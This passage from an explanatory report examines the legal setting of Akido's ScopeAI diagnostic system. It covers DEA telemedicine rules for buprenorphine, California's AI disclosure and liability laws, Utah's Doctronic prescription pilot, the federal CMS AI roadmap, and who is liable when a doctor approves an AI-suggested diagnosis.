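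Buprenorphine is a controlled drug. Methadone is more tightly controlled, and patients being treated for addiction normally get it through certified programmes instead of an ordinary prescription. Naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids, is not a controlled drug, so the Act does not apply to it.

The prescriber has to conduct the examination, so an outreach worker's visit doesn't count. Once an Akido doctor has examined a patient in person, that doctor can prescribe buprenorphine remotely without special registration. For other patients, the Act allows exceptions for telemedicine, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has just changed one of them.

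DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), a final rule that takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates a permanent registration for clinicians who prescribe controlled drugs to patients they have never examined in person. These clinicians must check prescription databases in the patient's state, their own state and certain others to see what else the patient has been prescribed. According to Kuntz (2026), in *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule*, they also need a separate $55 DEA registration for each state where they treat patients. The fee is unlikely to deter Akido, but a doctor in California covering evening reviews for Rhode Island would need the extra registration as well as permission to practise there.

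The DEA expects to open applications by 15 June 2027, and the temporary rules from the Covid pandemic will last until 15 August. Clinicians who apply by the August date can continue prescribing by video while they wait for a decision. In a press release about the rule, DEA (2026) said clinicians could still use audio-only calls to prescribe certain medicines for opioid addiction, subject to other requirements.

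Buprenorphine may be easier to prescribe remotely. A separate DEA rule from January 2025 lets a clinician start a patient on up to six months of the drug by phone or video after checking the state's prescription database. The new rule doesn't change the Act's other telemedicine exceptions, so this one appears to remain in effect. But Kuntz includes buprenorphine among the drugs that will require the new registration when a clinician prescribes by video without an in-person visit, so clinicians would be wise to confirm which rule covers them.

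For a new patient who needs buprenorphine, all of these remote routes involve a live conversation with the prescriber. A doctor who had never examined the patient and only reviewed ScopeAI's note afterward would not seem to qualify. Akido has not explained which route it uses, but it has several lawful options, including sending a doctor to the encampment or having a doctor call while the outreach worker is there. A call would fit easily within the four hours in which Akido's partner says treatment can begin.

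### What patients hear about the AI

A medical assistant at an Akido cardiology clinic told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that he tells patients an AI system is listening to gather information for their doctor. He does not tell them that it suggests diagnoses. Ezekiel Emanuel, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, objected that patients might not realise how much an algorithm was influencing their care.

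The assistant's statement was true, but it described an AI scribe. A patient who heard it would probably assume that the assistant was choosing the questions and that the doctor would work out the diagnosis from the answers. One assistant's account doesn't establish what Akido tells every patient, and the company may have changed its script since then. Akido has not published its wording.

Telling patients about the recording serves a legal purpose, because California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before someone records it. In New York and Rhode Island, one participant's consent is usually enough. A patient who agrees to be recorded may still not understand what the software will do with the recording.

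California has two newer laws on AI in health care. One of them, AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to clinics that use generative AI to produce written or spoken communications about a patient's health. The clinic must tell the patient that AI generated the communication and explain how to reach a human. The clinic is exempt if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the communication first.

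A treatment plan that an Akido doctor has approved therefore needs no AI label. The interview questions are harder to classify. ScopeAI generates them during the visit, and no doctor reads them before the patient hears them. Akido could argue that AB 3030 doesn't cover a question like "Do your ankles swell?" because it requests information about the patient's health instead of providing it. The law's text doesn't settle the point. If the law does cover the questions, telling patients that an AI is listening would not be enough, because they would also have to be told that the AI generates what the assistant reads out.

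Under AB 3030, a doctor who reviews an AI-generated plan does not have to tell the patient about the AI, even if the review takes ten seconds. The exception for reviewed communications is understandable, since doctors would soon tire of labelling every letter that software helped them write. But it relies on careful review, which research on automation bias gives reason to doubt.

AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits companies from using words in an AI product or its advertising that imply a licensed human is providing the care when AI is. It also lets licensing boards enforce existing restrictions on titles such as "doctor" against companies that develop or use AI. "Care Guide", Akido's name for its facilitators, seems harmless. "AI-powered doctors", which was still on Akido's careers page in June 2026, is riskier. Akido could argue that the phrase openly mentions AI, that it was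 addressing engineers and not patients, and that doctors approve the care. The law may be one reason Akido worded its July announcement more cautiously, though the company has not said so.

Neither AB 3030 nor AB 489 clearly requires Akido to tell patients that ScopeAI suggested their diagnosis. Ordinary consent law doesn't either, because it mainly concerns the risks of a proposed treatment and the alternatives to it, not how the doctor arrived at it. California's attorney general went further in 2025, advising health care companies to be open with patients about how they use AI in decisions and whether they train it on patients' information. Both points apply to Akido, which uses clinicians' feedback to refine ScopeAI. But both laws and the advice cover only California, so patients in New York and Rhode Island can't rely on them.

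Akido could meet Emanuel's objection by having the assistant take about ten seconds to say, "An AI is choosing my questions and will suggest a diagnosis. A doctor will read it and decide what to do. You can ask to speak to the doctor." Some patients might refuse, and Akido would have to offer them something else, but the chance that they would refuse is a reason to tell them. Patients can't choose the traditional appointment that Samant says is available if they don't know how a ScopeAI appointment works.

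### Utah's alternative

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot that explicitly permits Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor. The pilot excludes drugs with a high risk of abuse, and doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI could work alone.

Renewing a blood pressure prescription is much simpler than diagnosing a new patient who is short of breath. A clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, so the AI only has to decide whether it is still safe to continue. ScopeAI handles harder and more varied problems, but a clinician approves each answer.

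The two approaches also differ in who sets the limits. In Utah, the state agreed to a list of medicines and a number of supervised cases before it allowed more autonomy. Akido itself chooses which specialties ScopeAI enters, how accurate it must be and how long doctors spend on their reviews. Because the law treats an Akido doctor's approval as the safeguard, regulators appear to oversee ScopeAI's diagnoses less directly than Utah oversees Doctronic's simple prescription renewals.

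Akido could propose something similar in the states where it operates while still requiring a doctor's approval. For example, it could agree with a regulator that a doctor will speak to every patient in a new specialty until ScopeAI has handled several hundred cases with a low enough error rate.

### The federal roadmap

The US government wants to allow wider use of AI in medicine. On 13 November 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the two public insurance programmes at the federal level, posted an eight-page plan called "A Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap". The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The plan is not a rule, and it creates no duty to use AI and no billing code, according to *Ten AI uses in anesthesia. Two are ready for cautious use* (2026) from Loading Dose AI, a newsletter for clinicians.

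The roadmap's standard for safety and effectiveness is "better than today". AI would start with lower-risk uses and get more autonomy as evidence accumulated. The FDA might assess some products by their competence, much as hospitals check a doctor's credentials. Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* that the administration also wants national standards, so that developers don't have to follow different rules in each state. This would be convenient for Akido, which works in three states, but it could weaken protections such as AB 3030.

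"Better than today" is a sensible standard only if someone specifies which care ScopeAI is being compared with. ScopeAI could meet the standard more easily in an encampment than in a clinic with good family doctors, and a national average would hide the difference. Loading Dose AI reported that the roadmap's evidence relies heavily on benchmarks and simulated cases, including tests of Microsoft's diagnostic system. The trial at Penda's clinics in Kenya is a reason not to rely on this kind of evidence, because better diagnoses there did not clearly make patients healthier.

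The payment proposals could matter more to Akido than the safety standard. CMS wants to pay for results in areas such as prevention and chronic disease. Its ACCESS pilot pays technology companies for some chronic care, and CMS expects to extend it to primary care. AI-led services could join other payment experiments if they can pass patients to a human clinician. The plan also mentions working with states to test new Medicaid payment methods.

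Paying for results would weaken the incentive to approve notes quickly, but Akido would have to measure patients' health in a way that CMS accepted. Bettelheim noted that under the current system, Medicare could keep paying rates based on a doctor's labour for services that now need much less of it.

### Who is liable for a mistake the doctor approved?

The roadmap has two sentences on liability. It predicts that clearer routes to approval and payment will "naturally lead to clearer ownership of liability". Until that happens, the doctor who approved the plan is the most obvious person to sue.

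Health care providers in most states remain liable when they use an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, who runs the industry group Coalition for Health AI (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He was commenting on a dispute between hospitals and AI companies over who should take responsibility as the software becomes more independent. To win a malpractice case, a patient generally has to prove that the care fell below what a reasonable clinician would have provided and that this caused harm.

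Suppose the breathless woman has a blood clot in her lung. ScopeAI doesn't ask about her legs and suggests COPD, the doctor approves an inhaler, and she collapses two days later. Her lawyer would ask why the doctor ruled out a clot without speaking to her. "The software didn't mention it" would be a weak defence, because the doctor was there to catch that kind of mistake. The transcript could make the case easier to prove, since it would show which questions were never asked.

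Akido would probably be a defendant too. Employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence at work, although the unclear ownership of Akido's Californian practices could make it harder to establish who employs the doctor. The patient could also argue that Akido trained the assistant badly or gave the doctor too little time. She could claim that ScopeAI itself was defective, but that claim would be less certain because American courts have not settled when software counts as a product for this purpose.

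Two California laws could make suing Akido more attractive than suing the doctor. In malpractice cases where the patient survives, the state caps compensation for pain and suffering at $470,000 in 2026. The cap protects health care providers, and it might not apply to a claim against the maker of defective software. Since January 2026, AB 316 has also barred a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

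The American Medical Association (AMA) wants doctors to bear less of the legal risk of using AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA's October 2026 issue brief gave doctors, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities. In November the AMA adopted a policy that AI may assist doctors but cannot hold a licence or a professional title. The policy would make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable if a defective product causes harm even though the doctor used it as intended and exercised sound judgement. A hospital or insurer that requires doctors to use the product would share liability with the vendor.

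Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported in *Docs' AI angst* that the AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA represents doctors, so it is not neutral about who should pay. Still, it is reasonable to put the cost of a mistake on whoever can best prevent it, and an individual doctor can't retrain ScopeAI or change how many notes arrive in an hour.

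Akido can do both because it develops the software, runs the clinics and decides how doctors use it. It therefore fits most of the categories that the AMA treats separately. Under the AMA's policy, Akido would often be liable when a careful doctor approved a mistake that was hard to see. But the policy is not law, and a doctor who approved an obviously dangerous plan would remain responsible either way.

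A doctor considering a job at Akido should ask who pays for malpractice insurance, whether it covers approvals made without speaking to the patient, and whether Akido would pay if the software was at fault. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for its Utah pilot, which Anderson sees as a sign that technology companies may accept some liability. Akido has not published its own arrangements. The AMA also wants legal protection for doctors who reject an AI's recommendation. This would be useful at Akido, where a doctor who calls every uncertain patient would approve fewer plans but probably catch more mistakes.
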